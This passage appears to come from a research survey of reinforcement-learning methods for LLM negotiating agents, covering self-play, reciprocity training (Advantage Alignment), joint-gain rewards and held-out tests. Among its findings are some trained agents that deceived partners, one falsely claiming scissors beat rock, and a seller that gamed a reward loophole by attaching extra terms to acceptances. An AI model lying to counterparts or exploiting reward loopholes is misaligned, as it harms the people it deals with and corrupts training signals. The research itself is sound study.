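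Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals with copies of themselves. The better-informed side did worse, contrary to what game theory predicts. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 70% of the surplus as the buyer and 29% as the seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side concedes towards the other's ambitious opening offer.

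They then trained Qwen3-8B, which wasn't one of the five, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero for no deal. They used GRPO and a related method called CISPO, which limits updates differently. With both, they replaced the rewards within each group of 16 attempts with their ranks. Dropping from the best price to the second best then lowers the reward as much as dropping from the worst deal to no deal, which weakens the incentive to close a deal. Without the ranking, the trained buyer's effect on prices was smaller but still large.

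A buyer trained to exploit its knowledge of both limits lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus against an untrained seller. With the roles reversed, trained sellers raised prices by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The untrained pair closed about 97% of deals, and the trained sellers' rate was 13 points lower with GRPO and 28 points lower with CISPO.

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so its untrained buyers lost money on average. Total welfare, the researchers' term for joint surplus, doesn't register this harm. The CISPO seller also seems to have pushed too hard for its own good. Its average gain rose by 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, both trained sellers earned less than the untrained one. (These gains are rough. The two sides' changes should add up to the change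 in deal rate, and they don't quite.)

In the self-play version, the same weights played both roles. The model became tougher in both, but two to three times more so as a seller. When it played itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed. When only the buyer knew both limits, CISPO training raised the seller's average gain by 0.15 and lowered the buyer's by 0.22. Total welfare fell from 0.90 of the available surplus to 0.83.

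That drop comes entirely from lost deals, since the price doesn't affect the total. In the main text, the largest welfare loss from self-play is 0.14. According to the appendix, that figure comes from the self-play model selling to an untrained buyer, and the loss was 0.08 when the model played itself in the same condition.

Chawla and colleagues found that training against a selfish partner made an agent more willing to compromise, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared that agent with others trained against easier partners, not with a competent untrained model. Self-play may produce less deadlock than training against an easy partner but more than no training.

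The evidence that training made the agents less honest is weaker than the evidence on prices. GPT-5.2 rated each informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, and the score fell by about 0.35 for the trained buyers and by 0.44 and 0.72 for the trained sellers. However, in a published example about salt, the opening messages before and after self-play training are nearly identical pleasantries about finding a fair price. The seller's offer rose from $5.50 to $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. GPT-5.2 rated the untrained seller's honesty at 2 and the trained seller's at 0. The trained seller's later messages may have been less honest, but GPT-5.2 may also be treating a greedy offer behind friendly words as a lie.

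### When holding out pays

An agent rewarded for its own gain in effect maximises its share of the surplus multiplied by its deal rate. Suppose a buyer can settle early for 25% of the surplus in 95% of negotiations, or hold out for 60% and close only 75%. Settling earns the buyer 24% of the surplus on average and holding out earns 45%, so training favours holding out even though the joint surplus falls by a fifth. If the partner refused more often, so that holding out closed only 35% of deals, holding out would earn 21% and training would favour settling.

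Deal rates should therefore rise if the model starts out making errors that ruin deals, and fall if it is already competent and its partner tends to yield. The table compares this explanation with the results.

| Trained agent and setting | Deal rate before | Deal rate after | Known errors before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30B buyer, training seller | 73.4% | 92.0% | Over budget in 10.4% |
| 30B buyer, GPT-5.4 seller | 60.5% | 75.0% | Over budget in 32.4% |
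| 30B seller, training market | 35.5% | 82.8% | Below cost in 14.8% |
| 30B seller, altered market | 73.7% | 70.7% | Below cost in 7.5% |
| 4B agent, Deal or No Deal | 95.5% | 99.5% | Loops |
| 4B agent, scheduling | 92% | 74% | Accepting the worst slot |
| 8B seller, GRPO | about 97% | about 84% | None reported |
| 8B self-play, CISPO, informed buyer | about 90% | about 83% | None reported |

The pattern fits reasonably well, but some of the fit is automatic, because a model that starts at 97% has little room to rise. The best evidence comes from within single experiments. The 30B buyer's deal rate fell when it opened too low and recovered once refusals had reduced its earnings. The 8B sellers held out against a buyer that would pay more than its own limit, so they had little reason to stop during training. The sellers' lower earnings when neither side knew the other's limit don't fit the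 pattern. They had apparently carried over a habit of holding out that was profitable only when the seller knew the buyer's limit. Bergemann and colleagues' 8B buyer is another exception, since reinforcement learning lowered both its deal rate and its share.

The explanation also implies that penalising failed negotiations should raise deal rates. None of these experiments included such a penalty, so they didn't test this. The 1-point penalty that He and colleagues used in 2018 didn't prevent deadlock with people, but their simulated partner rarely refused during training.

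With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.41 and failed in 25% of negotiations, while the GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.18 and failed in 9%. The GPT-5.4 buyer would score higher only if the penalty for each failure were more than about 1.4 times the entire surplus. The penalty for going over budget was only 1 in that experiment, so the buyer would then lose less by breaking the budget than by walking away.

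## Rewarding joint gains and training reciprocity

An agent rewarded only for its own gains has no incentive to limit its partner's losses. Researchers can change this by adding the partner's points to the reward. They can also train the agent to reciprocate by treating its partner well or badly depending on how the partner has treated it.

When researchers added the partner's points to each model's reward, small language models learned to cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents could exploit them. Reciprocity training removed most of this weakness, but about a quarter of the training runs failed, and the method has worked in only one family of language models. Most of the evidence comes from games that always produce an outcome, so it is more informative about missed trades and retaliation than about deadlock.

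### Three repeated games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested both approaches in three games of ten rounds each.

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** Each round has the payoffs described earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, or 5 and 0 if only one defects. The researchers labelled the moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise.
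- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both know all the values. In every round, each player has one type of item that it values more than the other does, and the third type is worth the same to both. The players claim items at the same time. If they claim more than there are, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims, so claims of 10 and 5 for ten hats bring in about 6.7 and 3.3.
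- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins under the same rule, but they can talk. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both make their claims. The program reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can catch a lie and respond to it.

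Suppose Ana has the winning hand in Trust-and-Split. If Ben claims nothing, she can take all ten coins, worth 100 points to her. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to Ana and 5 to Ben. By claiming everything, Ben gains 5 points and Ana loses 50. Over many rounds, two players who leave the coins to whoever values them more will average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything.

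### Own gains and summed gains

Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models through self-play, using a version of GRPO that rewarded each agent only for its own points. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were partly cooperative at first but gradually stopped cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

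The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the sum of both players' points, which is Liao and colleagues' reward with λ = 1. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two own-gain agents | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Two summed-reward agents | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed-reward agent and own-gain agent | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |

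The own-gain agent gained almost nothing by exploiting the summed-reward agent, since it would have earned about 50 points by cooperating. But the exploitation reduced the summed-reward agent's score by 32 points per round. The summed-reward agent could have avoided some of that loss even without retaliating. An agent that claimed all the coins whenever it had the winning hand would have averaged 25 points against a greedy partner, so the summed-reward agent must sometimes have claimed too little.

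The mixed pair of one greedy agent and one summed-reward agent still created more joint surplus than two greedy agents did. However, the summed-reward agent earned only 17.5, a poor result for its owner.

Agents trained on the summed reward learn little self-defence because retaliation usually lowers the total. If Ana has the losing hand and claims all the coins to punish Ben, she gains 5 points and he loses 50. This raises the total only if Ben then behaves better in later rounds. In self-play, her partner is also learning to cooperate, so she gets little practice with partners that need punishing. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had already found the same weakness in small neural networks that divided items (*Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The networks trained on shared rewards did well together but kept cooperating with agents that pursued their own gain and exploited them.

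### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque and colleagues designed Advantage Alignment to produce cooperation without this weakness. The agent still pursues its own points, but its training accounts for its effect on the partner's behaviour. An older method, LOLA, did this by simulating the partner's next training update. Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights.

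Duque and colleagues assume that each agent tries to maximise its own total reward, and that the more a partner expects to gain from an action, the more often it will choose it. Their derivation then runs as follows:

1. The agent's reward depends partly on the partner's actions, so the agent wants the partner to repeat the helpful ones.
2. The partner will repeat an action if it expects to gain from it.
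3. How much the partner gains depends partly on how the agent treats it afterwards.
4. The agent should therefore help the partner after rounds that went well for the agent, and hurt the partner after rounds that went badly.

In the version for language models, this becomes

credit for round t = Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

A is the agent's advantage and B is the partner's. Each measures how much better that player did from that round onwards than in other attempts at the same scenario. The number γ is slightly below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight. The number β sets the strength of the added term, so at β = 0 only the own-gain part remains. The credit then replaces the advantage in GRPO.

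In the second round of Split No-Comm, where the researchers used β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the added term depends on how the first round went for the agent. If it went well, with an advantage of +1, the term is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, times the partner's advantage. If it went badly, with an advantage of −1, the multiplier is −0.81. The agent might then have to choose between leaving some books to the partner, with advantages of −0.2 for the agent and +1 for the partner, and claiming them, with advantages of +0.2 for the agent and −1 for the partner.

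| Second-round choice | Credit after a good first round | Credit after a bad first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the books | −0.2 + 0.81 = +0.61 | −0.2 − 0.81 = −1.01 |
| Claim the books | +0.2 − 0.81 = −0.61 | +0.2 + 0.81 = +1.01 |

Rewarding only an agent's own gain would favour claiming the books in both cases. With the added term, training favours generosity after a good round and retaliation after a bad one. The small networks that Duque and colleagues trained on the prisoner's dilemma ended up playing something very close to tit for tat, even though the formula doesn't include that strategy.

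After a bad round, the formula favours hurting the partner even if the agent's own mistake was the cause. If β is too large, the agent can also earn credit by doing badly, because a negative past advantage multiplied by a negative advantage for the partner is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play. Training also requires the partner's rewards, which are easy to obtain in self-play but would rarely be available in live negotiations with another company's agent. The finished agent doesn't need this information.

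### Results with different partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment eight times on each game. In about half of the training games, the agent faced an older version of itself. The table compares these reciprocal agents with cooperative and greedy ones by average points per round. The cooperative and greedy agents follow fixed rules in Split No-Comm and are the summed-reward and own-gain agents in Trust-and-Split.

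| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two reciprocal agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Reciprocal agent and cooperative agent | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Reciprocal agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperative agent and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against a greedy partner, the reciprocal agents did almost as well as a greedy agent would have. When paired with each other, they reached 86% of the maximum in Split No-Comm and 83% in Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a player that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. Over ten rounds, that works out at 0.9 points per round for the reciprocal agent and 1.4 for the defector.

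In both splitting games, the averages include two failed runs out of eight, which produced greedy agents. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. In the failed runs, the models also increasingly ignored the required format, a form of language drift. A proof by Duque and colleagues suggests one reason such runs may not recover. Their added term has no effect once both players' strategies are best replies to each other, as they are when both players always defect.

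The failed runs also make it less clear that reciprocal agents partly exploit cooperative ones. If the agents from the two greedy Trust-and-Split runs earned 50.6 points and left the cooperative agent 17.5, as the own-gain agents did, then the reciprocal agents from the other six runs would have averaged about 43 points and their cooperative partners about 44, so these agents would not have exploited their partners. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 and 114, so the successful agents probably did exploit cooperative ones somewhat in that game.

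In a harder test, Piche and colleagues examined whether a new agent could learn to beat a fixed one. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on its own gains in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS accepted. GPT-5 nano was similarly vulnerable in a single run. When the frozen partner was a reciprocal agent, the new agent learned to cooperate instead, because acting greedily earned it less.

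This is the strongest result in the experiment because the reciprocal agent changed what a selfish learner found profitable. But the agent was tested against only one learning method, and a different method might find a weakness. GPT-OSS-120B might also have caught the false rule if it had reasoned for longer.

### What made the difference

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time and did three runs of each version. The table shows the average points per round when the agents played themselves.

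| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within the same scenario | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, every run became greedy, so the older partners alone weren't enough to produce cooperation. The older partners mattered in Split No-Comm but apparently not in Trust-and-Split. With only three runs per version, chance could explain some failures, but probably not the clearest ones. If each run had a one-in-four chance of turning greedy anyway, all three would do so about once in 64 tries.

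Comparing attempts within the same scenario was essential in Trust-and-Split. A player's score there depends heavily on the hands it gets, which makes good play hard to distinguish from good luck. Without the comparison, the agents changed little during training.

Training with more varied partners may make the added term unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own rewards in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple strategy drawn at random, and had to work out from the moves what kind of partner it faced. The agents learned to cooperate, but they defected when they trained only with each other or were given their partner's identity.

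Weis and colleagues attribute this to mutual pressure. An agent that has played against many strategies learns to adapt to its partner during the game, which lets another learner push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In the experiment by Piche and colleagues, using only older versions of the agent as partners failed, but this doesn't contradict the later result, because those versions are much more alike than randomly drawn strategies. However, the agents that Weis and colleagues trained were small networks that saw only moves and rewards, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for language models that bargain in words.

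Prompting worked less well than training. Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model exact instructions for playing tit for tat. In Trust-and-Split, for example, they told it to report its hand honestly, leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, and retaliate for one round after a lie or a greedy claim. The model followed the strategy reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't achieve robust cooperation in the other two games. A stronger current model might well manage it, and testing this would take little compute.

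Advantage Alignment also failed on Olmo3 7B. When the researchers trained the model on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 updates and it began to produce malformed text. They didn't adjust the settings for Olmo3, so the method might still work on it. So far, the positive results for language models come only from Qwen-2.5.

### Rewarding agreement between conflicting personas

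A reward can also target deadlock directly. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-14B discuss moral and practical dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend's affair to the friend's partner. The copies had opposing instructions, such as one to minimise costs and the other to maximise quality. They had seven turns to agree on a concrete plan, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had.

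Attempts that ended without an agreement received a reward of zero. When the agents did agree, GPT-4o-mini scored their final plan from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and the capacity to keep growing. Most agreements scored 4 or 5, so deadlock scored far below an ordinary agreement. For example, if seven of eight attempts score 4 and one fails, GRPO gives the failure an advantage of −2.65 and each agreement +0.38.

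The agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 also compared how well the final plans resolved the conflict. Leaving out cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers, it rated the trained model's plan better than the original model's 57% of the time when the models always produced their most probable words, and 63% when they sampled more freely. A model trained on the same ideal without negotiation did worse than the original, winning about 40% of comparisons. Practice at negotiating, or at least at answering dilemmas of this kind, therefore seems to have improved the plans in a way that training on the ideal alone did not.

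However, the agents had no private payoffs or reservation values, so the experiment can't show whether the agreements were good for both sides. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The conflicts were also fairly mild. Each agent was instructed to consider the other's aims, and even the hardest pair, one wanting a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanting some randomness, agreed 82.5% of the time. The researchers didn't test the parts of the method separately, so it is unclear how much scoring deadlock as zero contributed.

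The plan scores were not very reliable either. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues, its scores correlated at only 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers reply that plans that GPT-4o-mini scored higher also got higher scores from GPT-5.2 on average, and that only the ranking matters for GRPO. But GRPO ranks individual attempts, and with a correlation this low, the two judges would often disagree about which of two attempts was better.

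### Multiplying the gains

A summed reward takes no account of how the points are divided. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, instead multiplied the two sides' scores and took the square root:

reward = √(user's welfare × model's welfare)

In the earlier game with two hats and two balls, this would give a 5–5 split a reward of 5, and the division where Ana takes all 10 points a reward of 0. The best trade, 8 points each, would get the highest reward whether the points are multiplied or added. Multiplication would also avoid two drawbacks of the fairness reward that Chawla and colleagues tested with people, because it scores a 7–9 deal above a 6–6 deal and a 2–8 deal above no deal. But a deal that gives one side nothing would still score the same as no deal, and the formula would need changing to handle losses.

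GTAlign trained Qwen2.5-3B as a chat assistant for maths, writing, ambiguous questions and safety, and did not test the formula on bargaining. The user's welfare combined the quality of the answer with how short and quick it was. The model's "welfare" combined quality and brevity with how well the model followed a prescribed form of reasoning. The user's and the model's interests overlap much more than a buyer's and a seller's.

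The multiplied reward raised social welfare by 7.2% on average over the best alternative reward for each task. This comparison favours Zhu and colleagues' method, because they define social welfare by the same formula they used as the reward. But on all four tasks, training on the multiplied reward also produced a higher plain sum of the two sides' scores than training on an equally weighted sum did. In maths, for example, the sum was 1.03 against 0.92. This makes the multiplied reward worth trying in negotiation games.

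Zhu and colleagues chose conversations partly because training directly on games had gone badly. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a signalling game and Rubinstein bargaining, in which players take turns proposing how to divide something and delay lowers their payoffs. The rewards fluctuated widely and never settled. This instability is unlikely to be a general limit of small models or classic games, because Piche and colleagues trained the same model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and its behaviour settled reliably. It settled on defection when the model was rewarded for its own gain, and usually on cooperation when trained with Advantage Alignment. A noisy method of comparing attempts could be the cause, as it was in Trust-and-Split, but Zhu and colleagues didn't investigate.

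## Tests with new partners and new goods

Piche and colleagues trained reciprocal agents that coped with both greedy and cooperative partners, but in the coin game those partners ran on the same base model as the agents. A company that deploys a negotiator can't choose its counterpart's model, and its next contract may cover goods that weren't in the negotiator's training. Researchers check for such problems with held-out tests, which use partners, scenarios or games kept out of training. The mildest tests keep the same kind of game and change only the goods or the partner.

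In tests with other models, trained agents have mostly kept their ability to get more for themselves. Improvements in deal rates have carried over less reliably, and few researchers have measured the joint surplus.

### A ladder of held-out tests

Each step up this ladder rules out another way of doing well without general skill:

1. **New values.** The goods and the partner stay the same, but the private limits or point values change. A pass shows that the agent didn't just memorise prices.
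2. **New goods.** A pass shows that the agent doesn't depend on facts about particular products. If the contract keeps its structure, though, a car sale may differ from a software sale in little more than the names of the terms.
3. **A new model from the same family.** A pass shows that the agent isn't exploiting a quirk of one model. Related models may share the quirk, since their developer probably trained them in similar ways.
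4. **A new family of models.** A pass rules out family quirks, but not weaknesses that most language models share, such as a tendency to follow the first offer.
5. **People.** A pass shows that the agent's tactics work on partners who may get annoyed and leave.

Goods and partners vary independently, so an agent can succeed with a new family of models and still fail with new goods.

The fairest way to judge a trained agent with a new partner is to compare it with the same agent before training, facing the same partner. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earned much less with GPT-5.4 than with the seller used in training, but so did the untrained buyer. Leaving out the penalties for going over budget, training raised the buyer's reward by about 0.65 with the training seller and 0.36 with GPT-5.4, so a little over half of the improvement in bargaining carried over.

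### Four Gemma sellers

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar tested the first four rungs in one experiment. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The two sides always want opposite things on terms such as price, but on other terms they may agree or may differ in how much they care. Each side's utility runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

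In training, the buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the contracts covered eight kinds of deal, including acquisitions and job offers. For the test, the researchers drew new preferences, added used-car sales as a ninth kind of deal, and brought in two new buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each seller took part in 1,152 negotiations, 128 of them over cars.

The reward was the seller's utility if the two sides agreed and −0.3 if they didn't, minus up to 0.05 for malformed messages and up to 0.05 for prolonging the negotiation. Suppose a seller can settle every time for a utility of 0.45, or hold out for 0.60 and lose one deal in five. Holding out would earn 0.48 on average without a penalty for failure, but the penalty lowers that to 0.42, which is less than the seller would earn by settling.

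The penalty also makes even the seller's worst contract, worth 0, better than no deal. Sellers therefore can't learn from this reward to turn down a bad contract, and the experiment can't distinguish conciliatory sellers from accommodating ones.

The table compares each seller before and after 104 training updates. The score is the seller's utility, with −0.3 for each failed negotiation. Joint welfare is the sum of both sides' utilities, apparently counting only completed deals.

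| Seller | Score | Gain | Deal rate | Joint welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3B | 0.422 → 0.424 | +0.001 | 93.9% → 90.9% | 1.162 → 1.177 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 → 0.453 | +0.023 | 99.7% → 99.7% | 1.144 → 1.168 |
| 12B | 0.525 → 0.588 | +0.063 | 100% → 99.8% | 1.171 → 1.178 |
| 31B | 0.542 → 0.620 | +0.078 | 100% → 100% | 1.197 → 1.202 |

The gains were statistically significant for every model except the smallest. Larger models gained more, but size alone may not explain this. The two smaller models have a different architecture, the larger ones used more computation, and Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once.

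All four sellers in the table used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. When the researchers tripled it, the gains were 0.037, 0.089, 0.076 and 0.080 after only 56 updates. So the small models' poor results at the lower rate were at least partly due to the training settings.

The three larger models closed almost every deal before training, so the penalty had little deadlock to remove. The 2.3B model closed fewer deals after training despite the penalty. Its failures were concentrated in acquisitions, job offers and the break-up of partnerships, where it closed only 74% to 80% of deals. The deals it completed were worth more to it, but the extra failures cancelled that benefit. If failed negotiations count as zero, joint welfare fell from about 1.09 to 1.07.

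For the two largest models, training mostly moved value from the buyer to the seller. At the shared rate, the buyers lost about nine-tenths of what the sellers gained, and joint welfare didn't change detectably. At the tripled rate, the buyers lost about half of what the sellers gained, and joint welfare rose by 0.035 for the 12B model and 0.042 for the 31B model. Rewarding only the seller's utility can therefore lead to better contracts as well as a larger share for the seller, even with unfamiliar buyers.

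Much of the improvement may come from one simple tactic, naming specific terms in the opening message. The untrained 12B and 31B sellers usually opened with small talk. After training at the tripled rate, the 12B seller named at least one term in its opening message in 77% of negotiations, and the 31B seller did so in nearly 100%. They named about six terms on average. If the buyer had accepted the opening offer unchanged, the seller would have scored about 0.75, and the final deals scored only about 0.13 less. This fits the finding by Cosentino and colleagues that the final price closely follows the first price mentioned.

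Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results, and the 4.5B seller made its largest gain while naming terms in only 21% of its openings. They also didn't test a scripted seller that makes one ambitious offer and waits. Such a test would show how much of the trained sellers' success requires bargaining skill.

### Cars, and a buyer from another family

The gains were much less clear in the car sales. Bold figures mark the only two car-sale gains that were distinguishable from zero.

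| Seller | Shared rate, all deals | Shared rate, cars | Tripled rate, all deals | Tripled rate, cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3B | +0.001 | +0.006 | +0.037 | **+0.059** |
| 4.5B | +0.023 | −0.003 | +0.089 | +0.042 |
| 12B | +0.063 | **+0.032** | +0.076 | +0.020 |
| 31B | +0.078 | +0.008 | +0.080 | +0.006 |

With only 128 car negotiations per seller, the margin of error was about 0.03, as large as many of the effects. Tabacof and Joglekar had planned to double the number of negotiations if the largest model's result was unclear, but did not, because of the cost. They therefore treat most of these results as inconclusive.

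The evidence is stronger for the 31B model. At the shared rate, the 95% confidence interval for its gain in car sales was −0.019 to +0.037, well below its overall gain of 0.078. The result at the tripled rate was similar. The model therefore probably improved less on car sales, perhaps because it already scored 0.638 on them before training, compared with 0.542 overall. Cars were the only new kind of deal tested, so it's impossible to say whether the gain was smaller because the goods were new.

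The researchers also trained the 2.3B seller at ten times the shared rate, which raised its average score with the two new buyers by 0.050, compared with 0.037 at triple the rate. However, its score rose by 0.112 with GPT-5.6-Terra and fell by 0.012 with Claude Sonnet 5. The training buyers were also GPT models, so the seller had apparently learned to exploit habits that GPT-5.6-Terra shared with them. But there was only one test buyer from each family, so the cause could also be a difference between these two models.

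This seller closed only 87.6% of its deals, and in the failures it kept making counter-offers without conceding. It had also learned to use a loophole in the training program, which counted new terms as agreed when a seller attached them to its acceptance. The test ignored such terms, but the seller still attached them to 56% of its closing acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers. By contrast, the 31B seller trained at the tripled rate did equally well with both buyers, so a strong own-gain reward doesn't have to produce skills that work on only one family.

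### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for mixed-motive scenarios, in which the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions it had to answer before acting. The contest therefore involved no negotiation training and tested how well agent designs generalise.

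There were five settings:

- merchants haggling over fruit
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- workers deciding whether to strike
- friends choosing a pub
- reality-show contestants playing short social dilemmas

The teams developed their agents on public versions of the scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times, partners and numbers of players. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent were the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when others didn't. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the rest of the group behaved.

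A language model scored each player's result, and the organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result and 1 was the highest. The average was 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent.

The 43% figure is based on the agents' own results, not the share of the available joint surplus they achieved, on the reasoning that players in most of these scenarios can do well only by finding mutual gains. The organisers also included some uncooperative partners, with whom even a perfect agent might score well below 1.

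Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to negotiate, persuade, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill separating the best agents from the baseline, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But 14 scenarios from five settings are too few to distinguish the effects of these skills from everything else that made a scenario difficult.

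In the logs, agents got distracted, made selfish choices and acted against their own stated strategies. Polite bargaining also sometimes ended in deadlock. One fruit merchant appealed to "a fair price for both of us" and made small counter-offers, but didn't reach a deal.

Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so they may have tuned their designs too closely to them. Smith and colleagues accept that this may explain the low scores, rather than a limit on what language models can do. Rankings also changed with the partners. The agent that led the first stage had the lowest rating of the six finalists when they played each other, and the agent that had been fourth won. Some of this could be chance, because the leading ratings were close.

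### People

Recent evidence is scarcest for tests with human partners. In one exercise in *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had students sell to an AI buyer, and about 82 of 89 negotiations ended in a deal. The agents relied on prompts and supporting code, so the result can't show whether trained behaviour carries over to people.

An agent may also reach deals with people at a high rate while bargaining differently from them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that some models looked like adequate substitutes for human negotiators when judged by total surplus alone, although they behaved differently. People seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. An agent that ignores such rules might do well with other models but lose deals with people.

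### Which gains carried over

The table shows results for trained agents that negotiated with partners they hadn't trained with. "Rose" and "fell" compare each agent with its untrained or imitation-trained version, unless the row gives another comparison. Failed negotiations count as zero joint surplus, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Trained agent | New partner | Own gain | Deal rate | Joint surplus |
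| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues, self-play seller | Untrained copy | — | Fell | Fell |
| Piche and colleagues, reciprocal agent compared with own-gain agent | Cooperative agent | Fell | — | Rose |
| Piche and colleagues, reciprocal agent compared with summed-reward agent | Greedy agent | Rose | — | Fell |
| Liu and colleagues, seller | Buyers from other training stages | Rose | About the same | Unclear |
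| Liu and colleagues, buyer | GPT-5.4 | Rose | Rose | Probably rose |
| Bergemann and colleagues, imitation | o3-mini | Rose in 3 of 4 cases | Fell in 3 of 4 | Probably fell in 3 of 4 |
| Bergemann and colleagues, imitation then reinforcement learning | o3-mini | Rose in 1 of 4 cases | About the same | About the same |
| Tabacof and Joglekar, 4.5B to 31B | New GPT and Claude models | Rose | Stayed near 100% | Flat or rose |
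| Tabacof and Joglekar, 2.3B at shared rate | New GPT and Claude models | Flat | Fell slightly | Fell slightly |
| Tabacof and Joglekar, 2.3B at ten times the rate | New GPT and Claude models | Rose with GPT only | Fell | Fell |
| Verma and colleagues, trained on recorded negotiations | Automated buyers | — | Rose | — |
| Lewis and colleagues, own-gain reward | People | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| He and colleagues, own-gain reward | People | Fell | Fell | — |
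| He and colleagues, reward for equal scores | People | — | Rose | — |
| Chawla and colleagues, fair reward or tougher partner, compared with standard own-gain agent | People | No clear change | Rose | Rose |
| Liao and colleagues, own-score self-play | People | Rose | Rose | — |
| Liao and colleagues, joint-score self-play | People | — | Rose | Rose |
| Liao and colleagues, competitive self-play | People | — | Only about 5% | — |

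The agents' own gains usually carried over to new models, even when deal rates didn't. But the carryover can be partial. In the altered market, the seller contacted only about 2.4 of the five buyers on average. It chose the buyer with the highest budget in 71% of its sales, while simply picking the highest opening offer would have identified that buyer 64% of the time.

Deal rates rose most clearly when the agent stopped making errors that would lose deals with almost any partner, as with GPT-3.5 and the 30B buyer, or when researchers changed the reward or the training partner, as He, Chawla and their colleagues did.

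GPT-3.5 is the only large language model in the table that negotiated with people after training. The newer models learned to open with ambitious offers and concede little, which worked well against GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. People might accept such offers too, or they might walk away, as many did from the stubborn agents of 2017.

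## Tests in new games and new framings

Held-out tests with new buyers and new goods keep the rules of the negotiation the same. Some researchers have gone further by training a model to cooperate in one game, then testing it under different rules or in the same game presented with a different story.

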